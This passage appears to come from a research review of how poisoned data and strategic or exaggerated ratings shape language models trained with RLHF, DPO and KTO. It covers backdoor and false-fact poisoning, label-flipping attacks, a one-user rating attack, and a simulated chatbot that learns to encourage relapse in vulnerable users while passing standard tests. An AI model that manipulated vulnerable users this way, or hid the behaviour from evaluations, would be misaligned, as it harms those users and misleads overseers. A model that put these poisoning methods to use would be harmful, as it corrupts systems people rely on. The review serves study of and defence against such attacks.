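| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
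| about 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

In three of the four rows the effects are within two points of each other, so the number of poisoned tokens predicts the result better than their share does. This comparison isn't a clean test, because the larger models might also learn faster from the same number of examples. But it shows that a small share can have an effect without a trigger.

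A likely reason is that little of the ordinary text competed with the preference. Few web pages compare Citroën with Renault for driving on rough roads, so ten times as much ordinary text may add very little about that comparison. The two companies' names then act much like a trigger. A preference for blunt or gentle answers is different, because nearly every rated answer has some tone and so bears on it.

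The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary chat and safety examples. The smallest model kept 7.4 of the 18.6 points it had gained at a poison share of 0.1%, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. In the largest model, the final effect was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in both the number and share of poisoned examples made no clear difference. Graf and colleagues did not establish why larger models lost more of the effect. The loss is a little surprising if only relevant clean data can counteract poison, since the chat examples presumably said little about these companies. They may have taught the models to answer questions more even-handedly. The file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, by contrast, still worked after this kind of training.

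### False facts against true ones

Facts make a better test of contested behaviour, because a researcher can count the true and false statements. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text containing only true and false versions of 52 simple facts, such as that the fastest animal is the cheetah or that it is the tiger. The poisoned share is therefore the share of false statements among statements on the same subjects.

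When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it only 27% to 33% of the time, presumably because the original pretraining had already taught them the right answers. At 90% and above they gave it more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model.

All the runs were equally long, so the number of false statements rose with their share, and the main results can't separate the two effects. When every statement was false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. The full runs lasted 12,000 steps, so at the same rate, a run in which 10% of the statements were false would have contained about 120,000 tokens of false text. That is at least as much as had produced a visible shift when nothing contradicted it, but with nine true statements for every false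 one, the models gave the false answer less than a tenth of the time. This rough estimate suggests that the share of false statements mattered, rather than their number.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training two small Qwen models on sentences about the capitals of countries. Each of the 11 countries they targeted had 465 true statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and they added false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, the models favored the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000 they favored it in all of them.

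Preference shifted to the false capital at about the point where false statements equaled true ones in number. The strength of the preference also roughly tracked the share of false statements. With 100 false statements per country, which made up 17.7% of the statements about that country, the smaller model gave the false capital 17.4% of the probability it divided between the two candidates. With 1,000, false statements made up 68.3% and the false capital received 61.3%. The close match is partly luck, since a model trained without false statements already gave the wrong capital 5% to 9%, but the pattern still clearly resembles a vote count.

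Tian and Rizoiu did not vary the number of true statements, which would have shown directly whether more true statements require more false ones to overcome them. They did test two larger models, Llama with 8 billion parameters and Gemma with 9 billion, using accompanying text that never mentioned the target countries and so did not contradict the false statements. There, 128 false statements per fact were enough for both models to prefer all 12 false capitals, whereas in the Qwen runs 500 only just sufficed against 465 true ones. The comparison is loose, because the experiment with the larger models used different models and a learning rate several times higher.

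The kind of clean data also mattered when it came after the poison. Tian and Rizoiu further trained the 1.5-billion-parameter models that had learned false capitals from 1,000 statements each. The models preferred the true capital in only 14 of 165 comparisons after training on geography statements that left out the target countries, but in 163 after the same amount of training on the true capitals. Souly and colleagues' corrective samples had also weakened their backdoors, but here there was no trigger to look for, and the corrective data only had to state the true capitals.

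False data can have effects that direct questions miss. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards using the model's yes-or-no answers. Across eight models with 1,000 false statements per fact, the false capital won at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the truth. In another set of runs, false statements replaced the true ones entirely, and later training on the truth restored the direct answers. Those models then got only 10.8% of the game's choices right, less than chance, while models with no false training got 88.4% right after the same corrective training. So relevant clean data can reverse the change a poisoner wanted and still leave damage elsewhere, though the researchers saw this consistently in only one of their correction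 experiments.

### Ordinary features that work as triggers

Honest votes offset a false vote only if they concern the same question, and even a huge dataset may contain few votes on some questions. In the invented vote count, suppose that only 500 of a million comparisons concern medieval falconry, and that honest raters preferred A in 70% of them, or 350 to 150. Adding 200 false votes for B would produce a tie, and adding 250 would give B the majority. If the reward model treats falconry as a separate subject, one person could cast enough false votes in a weekend to reverse its preference there.

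The enthusiast's 200 votes are 0.02% of the whole dataset but 29% of the votes on falconry. Her effect matches her share of the relevant data but far exceeds her share of the total, so a proportional bound on influence calculated from the whole dataset would be too low.

How much protection the other comparisons give depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. If it treats a question about falconry like any other question, the million votes on other topics keep the 200 votes from having much effect, but they no longer help if it has learned that falconry questions are different. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, many examples of the same task without the name taught the model to treat the name as what mattered, which suggests that plentiful contrasting data can encourage a network to draw such distinctions. An everyday feature is probably harder to isolate than an invented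 one, though, since Fu and colleagues' everyday question was a far weaker trigger than their out-of-place string.

A rare topic had this effect in Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment, which used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256,000 tokens of text that included 100 passages based on the posts, about 1.8% of the total. They then asked it general questions about the fires, almost none of which mentioned arson.

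The claim that there had been arrests for arson appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 when it had trained on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 when it had trained on neutral text. In a single run with 25 passages, the claim appeared in 6 of 12 answers. The researchers kept the total amount of text the same throughout, so they didn't test whether more unrelated text would have weakened the effect, and one run isn't enough to show how the effect varies with the number of passages. But a few dozen passages changed a small model's answers about a subject that the rest of its training text barely covered, and no prompt needed a special phrase.

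A language can also be such a feature. Graf and colleagues point out that poisoners may find it easier to saturate the available text in languages that have less of it online, which puts developers of non-English models at particular risk. The same would apply to ratings. If 98% of a chatbot's ratings come from conversations in English, a rater who writes in Icelandic competes for influence mainly with other people who write in Icelandic, at least insofar as the network treats the two languages separately.

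### Users as the distinguishing feature

The feature can also be the kind of person using the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, a second language model supplied the ratings, and the researchers updated the chatbot with KTO before the next round.

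In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. Most of them rated sensible advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The conversations also included some background on each user, which suggested that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

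Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. If the model had been unable to tell the two groups apart, the ratings of the 98% should have outweighed those of the 2%, as the honest voters did in the first example. But the background information distinguished the groups, so the majority's ratings did little to counteract the minority's. The researchers got the same result when the background hinted at a user's group through something other than gullibility.

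With 2% of users gameable, standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the change. The trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests, which contained none of the background information that set off the harmful answers. Mixing in public safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. This may be because the safety data, like the unrelated instruction data in the backdoor experiments, contained little about gameable users.

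Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, and note that nobody had to plan it. The gameable users weren't misreporting their preferences. They liked the answers they got, and training produced a model that pleased them without displeasing the rest. The researchers also suggest that users could, on purpose or by accident, train such behaviour into a model through their own feedback, so that it appears only with their particular profile. A chatbot that remembers facts about its users would have the information needed to identify that profile in every conversation. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to answer five different names in five different languages, which is some evidence that a single model can learn several such exceptions.

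The experiment does not show that one person could do this. The 2% were a group who all rewarded the same thing over many rounds of training, and all the users were simulated by language models. The group also influenced how the chatbot treated people like themselves. This mechanism would not help a rater who wants the model to be blunter with everyone, because her profile would distinguish her conversations from other people's, and only hers would change.

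## How far can a single user change a model through ratings alone?

Several teams have tested how much someone can change a model without a trigger if they have a labeller's or chat user's control over the data, or slightly more.

### Teaching a model about an invented animal

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use. The manipulator is a single user of a chatbot whose developers retrain it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. She decides what to ask and how to rate the reply, but she can't edit replies or interfere with the training process.

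A user who only rates responses can reward only what the model already says, and a model is unlikely to claim unprompted that a made-up animal exists. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, the user therefore puts a true statement and a false one in her message, asks the model to choose between them at random, and gives a thumbs-up when it repeats the false one. In a second version, she also includes the question she expects other people to ask, so that the model connects the false statement with that question.

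The random choice matters because KTO changes a model most when the model could plausibly have given either response. If the model never repeated the false statement, the user would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, her thumbs-up would change it little. In tests, GPT-5 repeated the false statement 43% of the time, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters 47%, and Zephyr, another open model of that size, 68%.

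The main experiments trained Zephyr on 2,000 samples. The manipulator supplied 200 of them, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model scored answers to general questions. The researchers combined these samples to simulate a chat log. After training, they asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, this time without asking it to pick at random.

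The untrained model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the manipulator had added the expected question. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so 51% suggests that the model had become unsure whether the animal exists, rather than convinced that it does.

The researchers also tested false financial headlines, such as a 9% fall in a stock index. The untrained model chose these 34% of the time, and 200 poisoned samples raised the rate to 80.7%. The effect became statistically significant at about 100 poisoned samples. When 100 poisoned samples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. One person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon, but a popular chatbot might collect millions of ratings, which would dilute those votes far more than 1 to 100.

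### Weaker results in open-ended answers

The same votes had a much smaller effect when the researchers asked an open question, such as what the animal is, and a second model judged the answers. The table shows the results with 200 poisoned samples out of 2,000.

| What the votes promoted | Training method | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | no clear effect |
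| False financial news | KTO | 80.7%, up from 34% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

Training on datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 samples did not shift the model's open-ended answers about the invented animals and the false news away from its original beliefs, even when 40% of the samples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 samples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false claim in 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues expect that enough votes would eventually change the model's answers, but 5,000 votes is already a lot for one person.

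The multiple-choice test resembles the manipulated conversations, in which the model also saw two statements and had to give one of them. The model may therefore have learned which statement to pick from a pair without learning to volunteer it. The researchers also trained the model differently for the open-ended tests, using a lower learning rate and three passes over the data to keep it from breaking down.

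When the researchers wrote the poisoned samples directly, as a saboteur with access to the training data could, the model gave the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers and 97% of multiple-choice ones. So preference training can teach a model a false fact, but a manipulator who can only prompt the model and rate its answers is much less effective than one who can write the samples. Most of the backdoor experiments let the attacker write samples.

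The insecure code was an exception. The votes rewarded code that skips a check on whether a website is genuine, and the trained model then left the check out of 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes work better when they make an existing habit more common than when they overturn something the model believes. In this respect, a rater who wants blunter answers is better placed than one who wants the model to believe in an invented animal, since chat models can already be blunt.

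The effects were small under DPO. The researchers don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but even an increase of 11 points is less than a quarter of the effect the same votes had under KTO. They describe the two methods' effects as comparable, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

### Why the ordinary ratings did not cancel the votes

Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that the manipulated samples all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings push it in directions almost unrelated to the false claim. They did not measure these directions, but a result about label flips shows how this could work.

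*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, in a simplified form of DPO, flipping one label changes the push on the model's parameters by a fixed amount. Suppose a list of numbers describes the features of each answer, and let $\Delta\psi$ be the difference between the lists for answers A and B. Let $m$ be the model's current lead for A, and $\beta$ a constant that the developers set. A label for A pushes the parameters by $\sigma(-m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$, and a label for B pushes them by $-\sigma(m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$. The difference between the two is

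$$\sigma(-m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi+\sigma(m)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi=\beta\,\Delta\psi,$$

because $\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(m)$ always add up to 1. A flipped label therefore pushes along the line on which the two answers differ, and by a limited amount. Other ratings can counteract it only if their answers also differ along that line. Two recipes for soup don't differ in whether they say that an animal exists, so 10,000 ratings of soup recipes leave the push in place.

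By contrast, the hypothesis predicts that the manipulator's effect on a contested behaviour such as bluntness should shrink as the dataset grows, because many ordinary ratings also affect that behaviour. This agrees with the earlier vote count. Hillel and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they varied the number of ordinary ratings but not how relevant they were.

### Flipping labels to get longer answers

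An older experiment did manipulate a contested behaviour, the length of a model's answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels in a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons without changing any prompt or answer. They wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost more to produce and to buy.

They started with the pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer and excluded those whose reversal would most disrupt how the reward model scores safety. From the rest, they chose the pairs with the largest difference in length and flipped 5% of the labels. They then trained a reward model on the data and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, they also flipped 5% of the labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

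| | Clean labels | 5% random flips | 5% selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer answer higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Average length of the final model's answers, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Prompts on which the answer was longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |

The clean ratings tended to go against long answers, so other raters' data was relevant to this behaviour. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the share that favour length by 5 percentage points. The random flips moved the reward model by 4.5 points, almost the 5 points expected if labels simply counted as votes, and the selected flips moved it by 8.7. This is one dataset and one behaviour, but it fits the idea that a person's influence over a contested behaviour roughly follows their share of the labels, and is greater if they choose those labels well.

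A single rater would find it hard to carry out the attack that Wang and colleagues describe. They assume that the attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which labels to flip, but a rater sees only her own labels. She would also have to flip 5% of the 330,000 labels, or about 16,500, which would take almost seven 40-hour weeks at one a minute.

When the researchers instead flipped 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks, the rate at which these appeared in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Using exclamation marks is harmless and ordinary, and raters who judge whether answers are safe probably pay little attention to punctuation, so the other labels would have done little to counteract the flipped ones.

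### Influence on the scores and influence on the answers

The exclamation marks also show that a small change in the reward model can become a large change in what people read. In the standard theory of RLHF, the trained model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\tau$ sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. If $\tau$ is small, the exponential magnifies small differences in score.

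In the earlier example, adding 250 false votes to 10,000 honest ones cut A's lead in the scores from 0.847 to 0.767. If $\tau$ is 0.1, that cuts the odds of the model giving A rather than B by 55%. With a million honest comparisons, the same 250 votes cut the lead by less than 0.001 and the odds by less than 1%. A proportional limit on a user's effect on the scores therefore allows a larger effect on the answers, though that effect still shrinks as relevant honest data accumulate.

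Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) saw a similar magnification in *Best-of-Venom*. They tried to make a model praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, without a trigger. They added comparisons equal to 1% of one public dataset and 4.6% of another, and had a language model write the answers that mentioned the target. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model being trained wrote 32 answers per prompt and was updated on the one the reward model scored highest.

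After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attempts had succeeded, meaning that the intended mentions were increasing and appeared in at least 10% of answers. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the model praised the target on at least 95% of test prompts, often when the prompt had nothing to do with the target. Criticism was harder to produce, and in five attempts it stayed at 3% or below.

These manipulators could write answers, which also went into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about raters. But after examining what each stage contributed, Baumgärtner and colleagues concluded that someone who could influence only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. Most attempts to promote an obscure company through votes would therefore fail, but this condition wouldn't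 stop someone who wants more or fewer jokes, warnings or bullet points.

### The fewest flips that would work

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* how few labels an annotator would have to flip to give a model a chosen behaviour. Their annotator can set labels but can't change prompts or answers, which they consider the most realistic case. In the simplest version of their theory, the reward model is a weighted sum of $n$ features of an answer.

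Let $\Phi$ be a table with one column for each comparison, containing the differences between the two answers' features, and let $\theta$ list the probability that each comparison goes to its first answer. Training on the labels depends on them only through the $n$ totals in $\Phi\theta$. Two very different sets of labels produce the same reward model if their totals agree, so an attacker can look for the set with the fewest flips. The condition that the flips $\zeta$ must satisfy is

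$$\Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),$$

where $\theta_O$ holds the honest probabilities and $\theta_A$ those of any attack that works.

If length were the only feature, flipping one comparison between answers that differ by 300 words would have the same effect as flipping ten between answers that differ by 30. This is one reason Wang and colleagues' selected flips worked better than random ones. Kusaka and colleagues find that an attacker can reduce the number of flips most when the dataset is large relative to the number of features, because there are then many interchangeable comparisons to choose from.

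If the new data are like the old, though, an attacker needs more flips in a larger dataset. If honest raters judge every comparison a second time, the totals double, and so do the change the attacker has to make to them and the minimum number of flips. But if the new comparisons are all between answers of equal length, they add nothing to the total for length, and an attacker who cares only about length needs no more flips than before. The number of flips therefore grows in proportion to the dataset when the new comparisons bear on the targeted behaviour as the old ones did, and stays fixed when they don't bear on it. The equation leaves out much of what a deep network does, including learning new features from the labels.

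### When flipped labels are only noise

Most of the recent experiments that flip labels without a trigger measure how much the model degrades, not whether it can be steered toward a chosen behavior. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters on increasingly corrupted labels. Between one-sixth and one-third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. When half were wrong, choosing answers by reward was no better than choosing at random.

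*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got gradually worse as more of its training labels were flipped. When its labels were clean, its answers won 50.0% of comparisons against those of another model trained on clean labels. Its win rate fell to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% at three increasing shares of flipped labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, found that every training method they tested on a small Llama model got worse as the flipped share rose, whether they flipped labels at random or targeted the pairs with the clearest winner. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that DPO was among the methods most sensitive to flips.

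Random flips weaken a majority without favouring anyone. If 70% of honest labels prefer A and 20% of all labels flip at random, A still has 62%. Its majority disappears only when half of the labels flip, which agrees with the result at 50% corruption. An exaggerating rater's false labels all favour her own preference, so they move the model further towards it than the same number of random errors would. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes annotation errors from targeted flips. Robustness to careless raters is therefore weak evidence of robustness to strategic ones.

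### No direct test of exaggeration

A limited search found no experiment that trains a model on sincere but exaggerated ratings. The closest studies differ from that case in important ways.

Hillel and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the situation of an ordinary user, because their manipulator has the same buttons. But she contrives her prompts, promotes false or harmful claims, and chooses her votes for their effect on the model. A user who exaggerates asks what she would have asked anyway and prefers the answers she rewards. She also has fewer chances to vote falsely. The rater in the earlier example, with her mild taste for blunt answers, could change only 27 labels in 100 by exaggerating. To flip 5% of all labels, as Wang and colleagues did, about 19% of raters would have to exaggerate as she does, all in the same direction.

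Misreporting can change more of a rater's labels when her preferences are weak. In a separate experiment by Wu, the experimenter secretly swapped the answers people chose for the ones they rejected, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If many comparisons are near ties for the rater, always voting for the blunter answer may change close to half of her labels.

Other recent work studies ratings that mislead unintentionally. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators may have had no settled opinion to exaggerate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when psychological strain shifts raters' judgements in one direction, the shift can remain even after averaging over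 many people. It proposes an audit for signs of this in finished models, but according to the paper, finding the cause would take data on individual raters or controlled annotation experiments.

Researchers could test exaggeration directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give simulated raters known preferences and generate two sets of labels, one that follows those preferences and one in which a single rater always picks her favourite style, then train a model on each. Repeating this with more honest ratings of the same style would show whether the advantage she gains by exaggerating fades in proportion to her share of the ratings.

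## What does a self-interested rater gain by misreporting?

An experiment on exaggeration would measure how much closer a rater gets to the model she wants. Theorists have defined that gain and worked out how large it can be under several ways of combining ratings. They assume the rater will use the finished model herself, so she gains from misreporting only if it produces a model she likes better.

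### The rater's utility

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an answer $a$ to a prompt $s$ by a list of features, $\phi(s,a)$, such as how brief or how funny it is. Rater $i$ has a weight for each feature, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less, and she values an answer at the weighted sum $\theta_i\cdot\phi(s,a)$. A model $\pi$ is worth the average value of its answers to her:

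$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\theta_i\cdot\phi(s,\pi(s))\big].$$

Let $D_i$ be her honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ the labels she gives when she misreports, $D_{-i}$ everyone else's labels, and $\hat\pi$ the training method, which turns labels into a model. The method is approximately incentive compatible if, for every rater, every misreport and any labels from the others,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i,D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]-\varepsilon,$$

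where $\varepsilon$ is the most that a lie can gain her. If the inequality holds with $\varepsilon=0$, the method is strategyproof. Designers of machine-learned auctions use a similar quantity, which they call *regret*: the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. They estimate it by searching for profitable lies, but as An and Du point out, a weak search can miss the best lie and make an auction look safer than it is.

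### A lie that pays

Some proposed training methods estimate separately the weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, then choose the model with the highest total value across raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a rater can profit by lying to such a method. Their example, adapted here to chatbots, has two raters. Ada puts a weight of 1 on brevity and cares about nothing else, and Ben does the same for humour. The model can give mixed answers, which score 0.5 on both features, or terse answers, which score 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour. If both raters are honest, the method chooses mixed answers, which have a total value of 1 against 0.75 for terse answers, and each rater gets 0.5.

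Now suppose that Ada claims to dislike humour as much as she likes brevity. Her false weight of −1 cancels Ben's, so terse answers win by 0.75 to 0.5. Ada gets 0.75 and Ben gets nothing. She could also win just by exaggerating how much she likes brevity, if she claimed more than twice her true weight. With nine raters like Ben, she would have to claim more than 18 times her true weight.

Another method chooses the model that is best for the worst-off rater. If Ben values brevity and humour equally, Ada can manipulate this method with the same lie. When she claims to hate jokes, she seems to get nothing from mixed answers, so she appears worst off and the method switches to terse answers.

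### One liar among eleven

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic labeller can make the trained model "almost arbitrarily bad". Their proof is an example with three features. To put numbers on it, suppose there are eleven raters and nobody can claim weights above 10. Ten care only about clarity, with a weight of 1. The eleventh, Ada, cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares how many semicolons an answer contains.

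The model can give either clear answers, with no jokes or semicolons, or ornate answers, which explain nothing, are full of semicolons and contain a very faint joke. Ada claims to have no interest in humour and to put a weight of 10 on semicolons.

| | Clear answers | Ornate answers |
|---|---|---|
| True value to each of the ten others | 0.9999 | 0 |
| True value to Ada | 0 | 0.01 |
| Total when everyone is honest | 9.9990 | 0.0100 |
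| Total when Ada lies | 9.9990 | 9.9995 |

The lie makes ornate answers win narrowly. Ada gains 0.01, and the ten others lose almost all the benefit they could have had from the model.

The size of the harm depends on whether one adds up the raters' utilities or averages them. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average, but this proof uses the total. If no weight list is longer than $B$ and no feature list longer than $L$, the total loss in their example is almost $BL$, while the average loss is only about $BL/k$ for $k$ raters. The example keeps the total fixed by giving each of the others a weaker preference as their number grows. With 1,001 raters and the same cap of 10, each of the thousand others would have a weight of 0.01 on clarity and could lose no more than that.

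A similar limit holds in general for methods that maximise the total of the reported weights. Let $y$ be the winning style when Ada is honest, $y'$ the winner when she reports false weights $\tilde\theta$, and $\theta_i$ the other raters' weights. Since $y'$ beats $y$ once she lies,

$$\sum_{\text{others}}\theta_i\cdot\big(\phi(y)-\phi(y')\big)\;\le\;\tilde\theta\cdot\big(\phi(y')-\phi(y)\big)\;\le\;2BL.$$

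The left side is the others' total loss. It cannot exceed $2BL$ however many raters there are, so the average loss is at most $2BL/k$. With a cap on the weights that anyone can claim, this is a proportional influence bound that holds even in the worst case.

### When others care about the feature

The semicolons work much like a trigger because nobody else cares about them, so Ada meets no opposition. Unlike a trigger, they appear in the answers, so every user would see the change. Ada also invents a preference rather than just exaggerating one she has. If she only overstated her real taste for humour by claiming a weight of 10 on it, ornate answers would total 0.1 against 9.999 for clear ones.

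Ada's lie fails if each of the ten others dislikes semicolons with a weight of just 0.001, because ornate answers would then total about 9.99 and lose. Such a small dislike is enough partly because the margin in the example is so thin. If the cap on weights were 20, each of the others would need a weight of about −1 on semicolons to stop her. Ada's claim must outweigh what all the others report about the two styles. Each additional rater who cares about clarity or dislikes semicolons increases the weight she must claim, while a rater who is indifferent to both leaves it unchanged.

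Indifferent raters do count when developers pool the labels, as they usually do. Suppose all eleven raters compare clear answers with ornate ones, and the reward model gives each style one score. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the ten others picks the ornate answer about 27% of the time. Ada's honest labels would give ornate answers 29% of all votes, and her lie raises this to 34%. Clear answers keep their lead because a comparison records only which answer a rater picked, so Ada's claimed weight of 10 gives her no more than one vote per comparison.

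### The price of ruling out every lie

A developer might therefore prefer a strategyproof method, under which no labeller can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even with unlimited data, such a method gives the $k$ labellers at most $1/k$ of the average utility that the best model would give them, or a tenth with ten labellers.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. The theorem applies to elections in which voters may rank the candidates in any order. If a voting rule doesn't use chance, can elect at least three candidates, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

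The argument turns elections into training problems:

1. Take any election and make each candidate an answer with a feature of its own. Each voter becomes a rater with a weight of 1 on her favourite, slightly less on her second choice and almost nothing on the rest.
2. Suppose that a strategyproof training method exists. Electing the candidate whose answer the method picks is then a strategyproof voting rule.
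3. By the theorem, this rule either obeys one fixed rater or only ever elects one of two candidates.
4. If it obeys one rater, her favourite may be worthless to the other nine, who all want her second choice. The total value is then 1 when almost 10 was possible. If it is confined to two candidates, all ten raters may want a third.

Letting chance decide doesn't help much. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two candidates. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all value the same second choice at 0.99. Giving everyone the second choice has a total value of 9.9, while picking a random rater's favourite has a total value of 1.

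The theorem doesn't apply to choices between only two options, where a majority vote is strategyproof. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this to find other strategyproof methods. They model the finished system as facing a series of two-way choices and settle each with a separate vote that counts only which side a rater takes, so nobody gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel. One such method picks a rater at random for each question and makes the choice she would make.

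Ignoring strength also has a drawback. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this random method can fall arbitrarily far short of the best total when a few people care enormously about something that a large majority mildly opposes. They did not find that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, where the random method lost only a limited fraction of the best total. The researchers described people's preferences with between 5 and 20 features, so strong feelings about anything else would not appear in the results.

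Developers could also pay raters for honest reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that elicit truthful opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and people who click thumbs-up in a chat window don't expect to be paid.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the $1/k$ limit by assuming that a model can set its average level of each feature independently of the others, so developers can make it as brief as they like without limiting how funny it can be. The best model then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive overall weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one.

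Their method estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from her own comparisons. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then chooses the model whose worst score, across all the medians within the margins of error, is highest. If its estimates of the reported weights were exact, the method would be strategyproof, as the median was for the raters who set a model's bluntness.

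*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that medians have long served a similar purpose in choosing where to put a public facility, since customers may misstate where they live to bring it closer. Using the median would also stop Ada's lie about semicolons from working. Ten of the eleven raters give semicolons a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever weight she reports.

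In practice the method has to estimate the weights, and an error can flip the sign of a median, which gives raters some reason to lie. With high probability, the most that rater $i$ can gain is of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons she makes, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when her comparisons cover the range of possible models poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Exaggeration that keeps the true signs doesn't weaken the guarantee on the model's quality and can even improve the result, because a larger weight is less likely to appear with the wrong sign.

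That guarantee on quality requires many comparisons from each rater. Part of the possible shortfall from the best model shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ as raters are added, but another part grows like $k\sqrt{d/n}$. To keep the growing part constant with ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons. The method also needs to know who gave which label. A company could meet both requirements with a small panel of paid labellers, but hardly with millions of users who each click a few times a year.

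The independence assumption is also strong. In the two-rater example, the terse answers were short because they left out the jokes, and such trade-offs give raters new ways to gain by misreporting their weights.

### A vote in which lying pays

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count when raters see randomly chosen pairs and always pick the answer they prefer. Voting theorists have long known that voters can get a result they prefer by lying under the Borda count.

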